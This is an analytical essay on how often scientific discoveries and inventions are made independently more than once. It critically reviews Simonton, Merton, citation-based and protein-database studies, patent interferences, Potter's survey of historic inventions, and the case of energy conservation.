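In another article, from 1986, Simonton ran six Monte Carlo simulations of discovery, in which a computer repeatedly draws random numbers and records how often each outcome occurs. All six started from the same chance mechanism, and he added complications one after another. He let possibilities run out, let scientists hear about one another's successes and failures, and gave discoveries different chances of success. The models produced the same distribution of grades among multiples but different numbers of nulltons.

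Two changes to Price's orchard show how this can happen. First, suppose that another thousand apples hang on branches too high for anyone to reach. Then 1,368 of the 2,000 apples, or 68 per cent, go unpicked. Now suppose instead that there are no high branches and that, after the blindfolded thousand have gone home, one person without a blindfold collects every apple left. Then there are no nulltons and 736 singletons. Neither change affects the numbers of doublets, triplets and quadruplets, so Merton's list would fit all three orchards equally well.

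The claim that more than a third of possible discoveries were never made is much less secure than the arithmetic makes it look. It comes from fitting a curve to discoveries with two or more discoverers and then extending the curve down to zero, where there are no data. Simonton's statement that technical advance is largely indeterminate depends on that extension. But the same uncertainty affects arguments that use multiples to show inevitability, because the list of multiples would look the same if two-thirds of possible discoveries had never been made.

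The simulations also left open how discoveries depend on each other. Every apple in the orchard is there from the start, but in science one discovery often makes the next one possible. Simonton used thought experiments to examine this part of the zeitgeist theory. If some apples grow only after others are picked, missing one can mean losing a whole branch of later ones, or people may still reach that branch by another route. We can't tell which happens from the distribution of grades either.

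To count nulltons, one would need a list of possible discoveries that didn't depend on what people had found. Nobody has such a list for most of science, and it is hard to see how anyone could draw one up for inventions. Historians can sometimes identify a nullton afterwards, when somebody makes a discovery that needed nothing new and could have come fifty years earlier, but only if somebody eventually makes the discovery.

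### Looking for multiples in 40 million papers

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Linzhuo Li, Yiling Lin and Lingfei Wu tried to find multiples automatically in citation data instead of using the old lists. They looked for papers that had each replaced the same earlier work, rather than papers that merely cited it, because two papers may cite the same work for entirely different reasons.

They measured replacement with the disruption index, or D-index. Take a paper and sort later papers into three groups: those that cite it but none of its references, those that cite both it and its references, and those that cite only its references. If the numbers in these groups are Ni, Nj and Nk, then

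D = (Ni − Nj) ÷ (Ni + Nj + Nk).

For example, if 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 80 cite only its references and 20 cite both, D is (100 − 20)/200, or 0.4. A high score means that people have stopped going back to the earlier work. Li, Lin and Wu argue that the most important comparison is between a paper and its most-cited reference, because that reference usually receives about 40 per cent of all citations to the paper's references. Two papers that displace the same most-cited reference count as "sibling breakthroughs", and so as a multiple.

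The index picks out some papers that scientists admire. When twenty scientists named important papers in their fields, the ones they called disruptive scored about 0.21 on average, which is in the top 2 per cent. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scored 0.88. But the study included only papers that scored above 0.2 and had at least 100 citations, which excludes some obvious breakthroughs. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's large language models, scored 0.03, although it was among the ten papers the scientists named most. An experiment that produced the state of matter predicted by Bose and Einstein, and helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize, scored slightly below zero because it confirmed an earlier idea rather than displacing it.

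The paper needed to show that siblings work on the same problem. It reports that a high-scoring paper shares a field with its most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, while two papers chosen at random would do so only 1.5 per cent of the time. This test is too easy to pass, because nearly all papers cite work in their own field. A fairer test would compare high-scoring papers with low-scoring ones. Sharing one of 292 fields, such as molecular biology, is also weak evidence that two papers solve the same problem.

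Independence is a more serious difficulty. Two papers can displace the same reference ten years apart even if the later paper's author read the earlier one closely. The D-index would not show this. The supplement to *Is Science Inevitable?* describes using a language model to sort papers into innovations of theory and innovations of method, but the questions put to the model did not include whether anyone knew of the other paper.

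Their main example shows the problem. They write that Watson and Crick displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's incorrect triple helix in 1953, and that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix in the same year. But Watson and Crick used Franklin's data, and the two papers appeared three pages apart in the same volume of *Nature*, which would be surprising if the teams had worked without contact. If Franklin was close to the structure on her own, that is good evidence that somebody could have replaced Watson and Crick, but not that two teams reached it separately.

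The article's second example pairs Alan Turing with Alonzo Church, who found different ways to rework Kurt Gödel's results about what mathematics can prove. The main text treats them as siblings who displaced Gödel, but a figure presents Turing as displacing Church, which would make Church his predecessor. The index cannot determine which Church was, and we would need to know that to judge whether the two worked independently.

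### What a long tail means for inevitability

Having selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020, Li, Lin and Wu looked at how many siblings shared each reference. They did not find a Poisson distribution. They found a long tail, meaning that groups with many members were much more common than chance would allow. They report the same pattern in four collections:

- Merton's 264 cases
- 1,434 cases that they credit to Simonton
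- 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, where similar structures counted as multiples
- 624 from their own citation data, which a language model identified

It is unclear who gathered the 1,434 cases. *Is Science Inevitable?* attributes them to Simonton and dates them from 1350 to 1990, but it cites a 1978 article by Simonton and a 1983 article by Brannigan and Wanner, both too early to include discoveries up to 1990. The largest collection Simonton mentions in his summaries from those years has 579 cases. Li, Lin and Wu also attribute the Poisson model to Merton, while Simonton credits it to Price.

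The long tail is believable, at least in Merton's data, where eleven cases had six or more discoverers and chance would produce fewer than one. The paper concedes that the tail contradicts the Poisson model. It is harder to accept the paper's inference that the tail supports Merton's central claim, that discoveries are inevitable because they come out of a historical context and not from isolated genius.

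A long tail could arise because far more people work on some problems than on others. It could also arise because people learn from one another, and a caption in the article does say that multiple discoveries "are not independent". This may mean only that one discovery changes the odds of another, which is compatible with each discoverer working alone. But if results or half-finished ideas were passing between the discoverers, many of these cases are not multiples.

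Even if crowding were the whole explanation, it would not help the case for inevitability. In another version of the orchard, there are still a thousand apples and a thousand people, but half the apples hang low and attract an average of 1.8 pickers each, and the other half hang high and attract an average of 0.2. The overall average is still 1. This orchard has a longer tail, with six or more people reaching for about five of the apples, compared with fewer than one in Price's version. It also has more nulltons, with 492 apples unpicked compared with 368. For a given average, uneven odds always leave more apples unpicked than even odds do, because an extra picker is more likely to be redundant at a popular apple than at an unpopular one.

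The paper's title describes breakthroughs as "multiple, not singular", but the study does not report what share of the 12,564 papers had a sibling. If the 624 multiples came from those papers and had two or three members each, they would account for at most about 15 per cent of the papers, and most breakthroughs would be singletons.

Crowding would make some discoveries more inevitable than others. In the uneven orchard, 17 per cent of the low apples and 82 per cent of the high ones go unpicked. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, similarly finds that in real research, independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and much less common for the rest. Several people may well be close to solving a problem that everyone in a field is working on, but that is no reason to assume the same of a problem that only two or three people have thought worth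 trying.

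## How often is the same discovery made more than once?

The frequency of multiple discovery depends heavily on which discoveries one counts. In studies that cover all the work in a field, important or not, the share of multiples ranges from one in several thousand to about one in twenty. In the one count that starts from a list of great inventions, more than half had a serious rival idea or effort. So the first premise of the argument from multiples, that people working apart often make the same invention, seems to hold for major inventions but not for ordinary research. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. These studies all have a denominator, which the early lists lacked, but some of the denominators are poor.

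### Asking scientists

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology whether anyone had ever "anticipated" them, or scooped them, as people would now say. According to Clancy, 63 per cent said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 16 per cent said more than once. Hagstrom also asked how much they worried about this happening in their current research, and 1.2 per cent answered that somebody had already beaten them.

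Clancy turns the 1.2 per cent into a rate per project. If people are on average halfway through a project, and the risk stays the same throughout, then about 2.5 per cent of projects get scooped before they are finished. This is probably too low, because scientists who had already abandoned a project after being scooped would have described a different one. The career figure is also evidence of a higher rate. At 2.5 per cent per project, it takes about 40 projects to reach a 63 per cent chance of getting scooped at least once, and the younger respondents can hardly have finished that many. But the scientists were judging their own cases, and someone who has just been scooped may treat two related discoveries as the same one when an outsider would not.

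The 2.5 per cent also covers only projects that were scooped. Every doublet also includes a project that finished first, so if the figure is right, roughly 5 per cent of projects are part of a multiple.

### Races to solve a protein

The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes that proteins fold into. Since the 1990s, most journals have required them to upload their results to the Protein Data Bank before publishing. The archive keeps each upload secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper does. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the upload and release dates to find teams that had worked out the same protein's shape before either could see the other's result.

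In one of these races, a team at Leiden University and another at the University of California, Irvine, were studying how an enzyme called cytochrome P450cam binds to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data in February 2012 and Irvine in September, but Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's paper came out in *Science* while Leiden's was still under review. The Leiden team added a note to its paper that Irvine had found an arrangement "essentially identical with ours".

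Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 structures, or just under 5 per cent. Rivals scooped 2.9 per cent of structures after their upload, a figure Clancy mistakenly reports as the share of proteins with more than one independent discovery. Both percentages are close to what Hagstrom's survey implies for a different set of sciences half a century earlier.

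These figures are also low estimates. Hill and Stein dropped races that ended within two weeks, including those where a journal published both papers together, because they wanted a clear winner. These near-ties are some of the best examples of multiple discovery. Hill and Stein also left out of their main count teams that had collected data but had not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. In the part of the archive with the necessary dates, they found 1,778 structures scooped at this earlier stage and 979 scooped after upload. If the same proportion held throughout the archive, the share of scooped structures would rise from about 3 per cent to 7 or 8 per cent. That would still exclude everyone who abandoned a project on hearing of a rival's result.

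The denominator is also too large, because many of the 67,297 structures are follow-up work on proteins whose shape was already known, and nobody could have been racing to solve those first. The archive sorts its contents into 30,153 groups of similar proteins. If each race concerned a different group, about 5 per cent of the groups had a late race between two finished teams. Other errors make the rate too high, since Hill and Stein counted two proteins as the same if their amino acid chains were at least 50 per cent similar. However, they got similar results on the effects of losing a race when they required a perfect match.

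The 5 per cent figure from protein research can't be applied to all of science. Each protein has one right structure, the proteins are known in advance, and nearly everyone uses the same technique to find their structures. Economists who study the minimum wage, by contrast, use different methods and data, so they can all publish without anyone getting scooped.

Scientists think races are much more common than this. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that someone would scoop them before publication. The average answer was 27 per cent, but the true figure for comparable projects was about 8 per cent. Only 9 per cent of the people they emailed replied, and those who had lost races may have been more inclined to answer. Even so, scientists' fear of being scooped is poor evidence of how often it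 happens.

### Words, citations and patents

Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for multiples in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health. They made a dictionary of the technical terms in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new terms from 2007 to 2011 that appeared again in a later year. They found 3,488 such terms. In 197 cases (5.6 per cent), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year.

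A new word usually meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another field, so a shared word may mean that two people saw the same use for that idea. But the 5.6 per cent also includes cases where one author introduced a term in two papers in the same year. Clancy guesses that the true rate is more like 2 or 3 per cent. The method also misses people who had the same idea but used different words for it, or who published in different calendar years, such as one in December and the other in January.

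Michaël Bikard (2020) used citations instead. When scientists repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in the same brackets, they probably regard them as two sources for one finding. Bikard found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Paired papers tend to have similar wording and to be published at about the same time. In a similar collection of 10,641 pairs, Shu and Pan (2023), in *The survival of scientific stylization*, found that journals had published 1,135 pairs, about one in ten, back to back, as editors often do to share credit for a simultaneous discovery.

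PubMed contained about 29.3 million papers, so Bikard's 10,927 pairs amount to roughly 0.04 pairs for every hundred papers. But most of those papers could not have entered his collection. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing both had to be available in full. Nobody seems to know how many papers met these conditions. If one in ten did, there would be about 0.4 pairs for every hundred eligible papers, and if one in a hundred did, about 3.7. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses any multiple in which the losing team never published or got few citations. Bikard's pairs are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common multiples are, though they are useful for studying what multiples are like.

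The lowest rate comes from patents. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. If two groups applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from the years when the disputes would have begun, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent. Counting two applications for each decision would double the rate to about 0.04 per cent.

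Multiple invention is more common than the rarity of interferences suggests, because an interference requires a second inventor who applies for a patent and is willing to fight for it. Gray dropped the matter in 1876, so Bell received his patent without an interference. Bell's company later fought in court with Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention. An inventor who hears of a rival's success and moves on to something else does not appear in these records either.

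Clancy also tried a looser measure, counting patents that examiners cited to block later applications that the applicants then abandoned. He estimates from these that up to 8 per cent of patented inventions might be reinvented over a later decade, but he is unsure how to interpret this figure. It includes people who knew about the earlier patent and changed too little, and it leaves out people who found the patent in time and never started. Lück and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of the patent office's decision to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. The number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 per cent, so inventors' inability to look up earlier work does not explain most of the overlap.

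### Potter's 190 inventions

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, examined the roughly 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which includes only those with a "profound, global, and enduring" effect on history. He looked up each one to see whether anyone else had been working on it, and sorted the results into three categories.

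The weakest category is a description of the same idea. Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and the materials of the time almost certainly weren't good enough to make it work. Potter counted the patent anyway because it described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. He would not have counted a wish for a better amplifier without such a mechanism.

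The second category covers serious attempts to make the invention. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, using high pressure and a metal catalyst. Wilhelm Ostwald had earlier tried the same general approach and failed, so the process counts as a multiple. The third and strongest category covers rivals who succeeded or came close, such as Edison and Swan with the light bulb, or Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce with the integrated circuit.

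Potter found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of the 190 inventions, or 55 per cent. Of these, 72 (38 per cent of all 190) had multiple successes or near-successes, and the other 33 had only descriptions or failed attempts. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others. Before Cyrus McCormick first operated his mechanical reaper in 1831, people in England and Scotland had made more than thirty attempts to build one.

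Potter acknowledges that many of his classifications were close calls. He could not decide whether Gray's telephone was a serious attempt or only a description. Vasily Petrov found the electric arc before Humphry Davy but doesn't seem to have tried to make a lamp from it, so it was unclear whether he had invented the same thing. Potter also tried to exclude people who had simply copied. Thomas Hancock, for example, began work on his vulcanisation process only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But when historians described two efforts as independent, Potter generally took their word for it.

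Potter recorded whether there were other efforts at an invention, but he gives no figures for how far apart they were. Lilienfeld was 22 years ahead of Bell Labs, which was not a close race. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) therefore claimed more than the count supports when it presented the essay as showing how often heroic inventors are really "the winners of close races".

### Eighty physics papers

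*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) seems at first to give an even higher rate. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn trained a model on the citations between papers. The model gives each paper two vectors, or lists of numbers. One depends on the earlier work the paper drew on, and the other on the later work that drew on the paper. If physicists go on to use two papers in much the same way, the papers' second vectors should be close together.

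The three researchers applied this to 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. They found 18,417 pairs that were closest to each other and had come out in the same year. Limiting these to papers with more than 300 citations left 80, which they checked by hand, classing 64 as simultaneous discoveries.

In 30 of the 64, however, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. These are not multiples in Merton's sense, since they involve no independent discovery. In the other 34, the authors acknowledged that others had made the discovery too, typically by remarking that they had recently become aware of similar work. Two papers reporting the same discovery count as one multiple, so if all 34 papers are in pairs, they represent only 17 multiples.

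The model had already picked out these 80 as likely twins, so 34 out of 80, or 43 per cent, measures how good the model is at finding twins, not how many highly cited physics papers are multiples. To calculate that rate, one would need to know how many papers with more than 300 citations the model passed over.

Kim and colleagues also found a fault in the disruption index, which *Is Science Inevitable?* relies on. A paper's score falls when later papers cite both it and a paper it references. If two teams make the same discovery and one cites the other, every later paper that cites both lowers the citing team's score. In November 1974, Burton Richter's team and Samuel Ting's team announced the same new particle, the J/ψ, and their papers cited each other. One of these papers scored −0.64, but would have scored 0.80 without the citations between them. *Is Science Inevitable?* kept only papers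 that scored above 0.2, so it excludes some of the clearest multiples in modern physics.

### Why the rates differ so much

| What the researchers examined | Multiples found | Out of | Rate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics' current projects, 1966 | 1.2 per cent already scooped | 1,947 academics | about 2.5 per cent of projects scooped | uncertain |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 3,279 structures in races | 67,297 structures | 4.9 per cent in a race, 2.9 per cent scooped | too low |
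| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 197 terms | 3,488 terms | 5.6 per cent | probably too high |
| Biomedical papers | 10,927 pairs | 29.3 million papers | 0.04 per cent | far too low |
| US patents, decisions of 1998–2014 | 1,329 interferences | 6.3 million applications | 0.02 per cent | far too low |
| Historic inventions, 1800–1970: successes and near-successes | 72 inventions | about 190 | 38 per cent | depends on the histories |
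| The same inventions: any serious idea or effort | 105 inventions | about 190 | 55 per cent | depends on the histories |

Some of the difference comes from definitions. A protein race counts only if both teams finished, while Potter's 55 per cent includes people who failed and people who never tried to build anything. Under his rule, every team that had made a serious start on a protein structure would count, and the rate would presumably be much higher.

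The studies also allow very different lengths of time between discoveries. Two protein teams have to finish within a few months of each other, and two papers on evolutionary medicine have to appear in the same calendar year. Potter's rivals could be decades apart. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on one in 1832, apparently without having heard of the earlier attempts. A chance of 2.5 per cent a year, if constant, would add up to about 40 per cent over twenty years, so a longer window could account for much of the gap even if the inventions themselves did not differ.

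Potter favours the remaining explanation, that important problems attract more people. Steel corrosion was expensive and lamps kept setting off explosions in mines, which led many inventors to work on stainless steel and safety lamps. They had the same materials and techniques to choose from, and often ended up with similar solutions.

Protein structures offer a way to test this. Hill and Stein report that those in a race received an average of 26 citations in their first five years, compared with 17 for others, and were more likely to appear in a top journal. Losing a race reduces a paper's citations by about 21 per cent, which lowers the racing group's average, so comparing only the winners with other structures would show a larger difference.

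However, citations accumulate after a protein's structure is solved, and a race might draw attention to a protein that would otherwise have received little. A better measure is how promising the protein looked beforehand. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used such a measure and found that more promising structures attracted more competition. Teams also finished these structures faster and at lower quality, as one would expect if they were hurrying to beat rivals.

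Hagstrom's survey also supports this. According to the abstract of *Competition in Science* (1974), scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to be scooped. Publishing a lot gives scientists more chances to be scooped, but the citations suggest that they were also working on problems other people cared about.

So importance attracts effort, and effort produces multiples, but the strength of the effect is less clear. When Hill and Stein restricted their data to match their survey question, mainly by looking at proteins that had reached *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, the chance of getting scooped nearly tripled, from 2.9 to 8.1 per cent. That is still far below 38 per cent. Potter's inventions, at little more than one a year worldwide, are far more exceptional than a paper in *Nature*, so the effect may be correspondingly larger for them, though the protein data can't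 confirm this.

Only discoveries that look important beforehand can attract rivals, but Wikipedia's timeline is a list of those that proved important afterwards. It includes inventions like the safety lamp, which people badly wanted at the time, and discoveries like electrical induction, whose importance became clear only later. Potter notes that the rate of multiples is high even with both kinds on the list, and concludes that important ideas which nobody recognises may not be at much risk of being missed. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he did not calculate a separate rate for each kind. The total could still be 55 per cent if nearly all the wanted inventions were multiples and few of the others were.

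### Does fame turn up more rivals?

Historians, patent lawyers and patriotic biographers have all searched for people who invented the telephone before Bell, but hardly anyone has searched for earlier inventors of a forgotten improvement to a loom. Lilienfeld's patent came to light because Bell Labs wanted to patent the transistor, and people still discuss it because the transistor became so important. If the transistor had failed, Lilienfeld would probably not appear on any list of multiples.

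This could make important inventions look more likely to be multiples even if they were not. Suppose that 40 per cent of inventions, famous and obscure alike, had a rival, and that historians found every rival of a famous invention but only one in ten rivals of an obscure one. Then 40 per cent of the famous inventions would appear to be multiples, but only 4 per cent of the obscure ones. Potter would have liked to examine a sample of lesser inventions for comparison, but he thinks this would be hard because nobody has written about most of them.

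The Protein Data Bank avoids the problem because teams have to upload obscure structures as well as famous ones. Hill and Stein also found the races by comparing dates and amino acids, not by reading histories. The link with importance still appears in their data, so fame cannot be the whole explanation, although it may well account for some of the gap between 8 and 38 per cent.

Only 5.6 per cent of the protein races had three or more competitors, whereas 85 of the 264 cases in Merton's collection, or 32 per cent, had three or more discoverers. Merton's cases are more important on average and cover longer periods, and both would raise the share. But a case with many claimants is also much more likely to be recorded in a history book, and once it is there, people look for more claimants.

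However, Potter found that the rate of multiples hardly changed between 1800 and 1970. If the number of known rivals depended mainly on the quality of the records, one might expect it to rise as patents, journals and company archives grew more numerous. The rate of successes and near-successes may even have fallen in the twentieth century, though the numbers for each decade are small and vary a lot.

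A more thorough search finds more of the rival inventors who existed, so if historians have searched harder for rivals to the telephone than to the loom, the low rates for ordinary inventions are too low, and 38 per cent may be about right for the famous ones. Fame inflates that figure only if it also attracts false claimants, such as people who copied the invention or made something different that later admirers described as the same.

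## Were they the same invention, made independently?

A list of multiples can wrongly include people who made something different with the same name, or who got the idea from someone who already had it. To find out whether inventions were the same and made independently, one has to compare them and know what each inventor had read, heard and seen.

### How alike is alike enough?

In the 1880s Gustaf de Laval in Sweden and Charles Parsons in England each built an engine in which steam turned a wheel without pushing a piston. De Laval aimed jets of steam at a single wheel, which spun very fast, and used it to drive cream separators. Parsons wanted to run an electric generator, and he sent the steam through many rows of blades, each of which took a little of its pressure. Whether this counts as a doublet depends on how broadly the invention is defined, because both men invented a steam turbine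 but only Parsons invented one that spread the drop in pressure over many rows of blades.

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler objected that the lists of multiples mistook several inventions of one kind for one invention made several times. In a 1978 article on the diversity of technological multiples, Edward Constant examined the cases of steam turbines and the Pelton wheel, a water wheel driven by a jet of water striking its buckets.

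No level of description is the correct one, and almost any invention can count as a multiple if described broadly enough or as a singleton if described in enough detail. But a conclusion drawn from a count of multiples has to use the same description as the count. De Laval's turbine is good evidence that someone would have built some kind of steam turbine without Parsons, but much weaker evidence that someone would have built one suitable for a power station. People who argue from multiples tend to count under a broad description and then draw conclusions about the particular machine that proved important.

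Patent offices deal with this problem by making inventors write down exactly what they claim. Two people who had each built a steam turbine would have ended up in an interference only if their claims overlapped, which is another reason American interferences were so rare.

It can be easier to tell whether two discoveries are the same in mathematics, because a conjecture can fix the wording of a discovery decades before anyone makes it. In 1926 Bartel van der Waerden posed a problem about permanents, which are numbers calculated from square tables of other numbers. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, reports that Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman both proved the conjecture around 1980. Nobody had to decide afterwards whether they had proved the same thing. Other mathematical cases are less clear. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about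 flows through networks in 1954, and Anton Kotzig in Bratislava independently found a restricted version of it in his 1956 thesis.

Some economists credit the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and the Stockholm School, a group of Swedish economists, with independently reaching the theory in John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Patinkin's *Anticipations of the General Theory?* rejects both claims. He argues that Kalecki and the Swedes mostly worked on different problems, and that where they did address the same problem, their work on it was not part of their central message. Patinkin credits a scientist with a discovery only if the scientist plainly meant it as one.

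This rule protects well against hindsight. Anyone who has read Keynes can find a sentence in earlier economists that sounds like him, although its author may have attached no importance to it. But the rule is severe. The liquid transmitter was an afterthought in Bell's patent application, so by Patinkin's standard Bell might not count as one of its inventors. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that the emphasis on a central message neglects what sociologists already knew about how knowledge develops.

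Whether to use Patinkin's rule depends on what one wants to know. Someone who mentions an idea in passing is unlikely to spend ten years persuading the profession of it, so he could not easily have replaced Keynes. But he has still put the idea in print, where somebody else may find it.

### Twelve discoverers of energy conservation

The case that historians have examined most closely is the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change from one form to another while the total stays the same. In 1959 the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn published "Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery", in which he named twelve "pioneers". As Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, explains, he sorted them into three groups:

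| Pioneers | Dates | What Kuhn credited them with |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer, Joule, Colding, Helmholtz | 1842–1847 | a general principle with numerical applications |
| Carnot, Séguin, Holtzmann, Hirn | before 1832 to 1854 | the belief that heat and work exchange at a fixed rate, and a figure for the rate |
| Mohr, Grove, Faraday, Liebig | 1837–1844 | the belief that a single "force" takes many forms and nothing can create or destroy it |

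So the grade of this multiple is twelve if a discoverer needs only an essential part of the idea, and four if he needs a general principle with numbers. According to *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019), the historian Kenneth Caneva showed that Ludvig Colding, a Danish engineer, had no concept of energy or its conservation. Kuhn himself said that Hermann von Helmholtz knew of some of the others' work. The grade falls to two if Colding and Helmholtz are excluded, leaving Robert Mayer, a German physician, and James Joule, the son of a Manchester brewer.

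Even the people in the first row were trying to do different things. Joule built electric motors and wanted to know their "duty", the engineers' word for how much work an engine did for its fuel. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, describe how this led him to the general relation between heat and work. In his best-known experiment, reported in 1845, falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a container of water, which warmed the water. Joule calculated that warming a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as lifting 890 pounds by one foot.

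Colding started from the religious belief that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so could not perish. *Conservation and controversy* (Kragh 2009) recounts that he took this idea to his teacher, the physicist Hans Christian Ørsted, in 1840, and that Ørsted told him to do some experiments. By 1843 Colding had found that the heat from friction was proportional to the work he put in. But he counted thought among the forces that nature conserves, and in 1856 he told the Royal Danish Academy that, as intellectual life grew, the supply of natural forces must be shrinking. The same claim about energy today would contradict the law of conservation of energy.

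The case of the French engineer Sadi Carnot is odder still, because the book he published in 1824 contradicts the idea that heat turns into work. In it, he treated heat as a fluid that did work in a steam engine by passing from a hot body to a cold one, much as water drives a mill by falling, and he held that none of the heat disappeared. Kuhn included him because of private notes in which Carnot had changed his mind.

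Kragh says we recognise only with hindsight that Mayer and Joule discovered the same thing. The historian Yehuda Elkana went further and denied that it was a simultaneous discovery, because different scientists had addressed different problems and got different results. Kuhn partly agreed. In a passage Whitty quotes, he wrote that one really sees the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon put the theory together.

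The numbers are better evidence of a shared discovery than the principle is. In modern units, Carnot's notes give about 3.6 joules of work for each calorie of heat, Colding's measurement of 1847 gives 3.7, and Joule's paddle wheel gives 4.8. The modern value is about 4.2, so all three were within 15 per cent of it. The three men had little in common in their metaphysics, but they were plainly estimating the same quantity.

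### What the twelve had in common

Kuhn named three shared causes to explain why so many people came so close to the idea between 1830 and 1850. Scientists had learned of many new processes that converted one force into another. Batteries turned chemical action into electricity, for example, and Ørsted had discovered in 1820 that an electric current could move a magnetised needle. Many people were also concerned with engines. And some had absorbed *Naturphilosophie*, a German philosophy that treated all the powers of nature as expressions of a single underlying power.

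Katzir reports that later historians rejected two of the three causes, which together would have strongly supported the premise that multiples come from shared knowledge and shared demand. Physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, so these processes cannot explain why the principle arrived in the 1840s. Closer study also showed that no important contributor had a connection with *Naturphilosophie*. The third cause, engines, still applies to Joule but not to Helmholtz, and Kragh denies that engines inspired Colding's early work.

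Kuhn also looked only at people who had succeeded. Thousands of engineers in the 1830s worried about the efficiency of engines without arriving at a law of nature. To know how much this concern with engines mattered, one would have to compare how often people succeeded with and without it.

The failure of Kuhn's causes does not necessarily weaken the case for replaceability. If Joule came to the idea through engines, Colding through God and Mayer through the heat of animals' bodies, then closing one route would have left the others open, and the result would have been more secure than if it had depended on a single shared cause. But this argument works only if the routes led to the same discovery, and the historians dispute whether they did in the case of the general principle.

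### What each of them knew

People can share knowledge and still make a discovery independently. Egorychev and Falikman both relied on an inequality from the 1930s, and neither had to know of the other's proof to use it. A claim of independence becomes doubtful when the shared knowledge is a decisive part of the result.

Francis Galton had already noticed how hard it is to tell whether a discovery was independent. In *English Men of Science* (1874), he wrote that the idea of energy conservation had "unnumbered roots". He thought that vague ideas circulate in conversation and literature until somebody quicker than the rest sees them clearly. Someone who picks up a vague idea in conversation has had some help, even though he has not stolen a discovery.

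Kuhn believed that Mayer, Joule and Colding worked in complete ignorance of one another. This is probably right for Colding in 1843, though by 1850 he cited the other two in footnotes. Independence looks doubtful for the larger group of pioneers. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, expands the list from twelve to twenty and finds that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. More people had read Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 than historians used to think.

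The same paper credits the chemist Justus von Liebig with stimulating both Mayer and Helmholtz. Liebig had written a muddled critique of the "vital force" that many people thought kept living things going, and it led both men to think about where animals get their heat and their power to do work. If this is right, their case is evidence that each could have made the discovery without the other, but not that they could have made it without Liebig. A common teacher or widely read author can produce a multiple among his students or readers and still be hard to replace. Merton's idea that one genius is worth several lesser scientists does not cover this case, because these scientists all depended on one person.

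Inventors can also learn from an object. Raw rubber goes stiff in the cold and sticky in the heat. Charles Goodyear found in America that heating it with sulphur cured both faults, and Thomas Hancock, who had worked with rubber in England for years, applied for a British patent on such a process in 1843, before Goodyear had applied for one there. But Hancock had already handled a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Even if he learned nothing about the recipe from it, he learned that the problem had a solution, and anyone who knows that has more reason to keep trying after many failures. Hancock's success suggests that a skilled man could find the process once he knew it existed, but it is poor evidence that anyone in England would have found it without Goodyear.

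Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, tried to measure how much such contact matters. They studied 3GPP, the consortium in which rival firms write the technical standards for mobile phones. Its records suit this purpose well. After each meeting, every member gets the same documents about unsolved problems, and the attendance lists show which engineers attended. The data cover 77 meetings of a radio technology group between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms.

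The two researchers compared pairs of patents from different firms. They took it as a sign of shared information if the firms had filed both patents after the same meeting, and as a sign of personal contact if both inventors had attended it. Pairs with either sign were more likely to be similar, according to a language-processing program, or identical, according to patent examiners. Personal contact had the stronger effect, raising the likelihood of similar inventions by a factor of up to about five, but to at most 2.3 percent.

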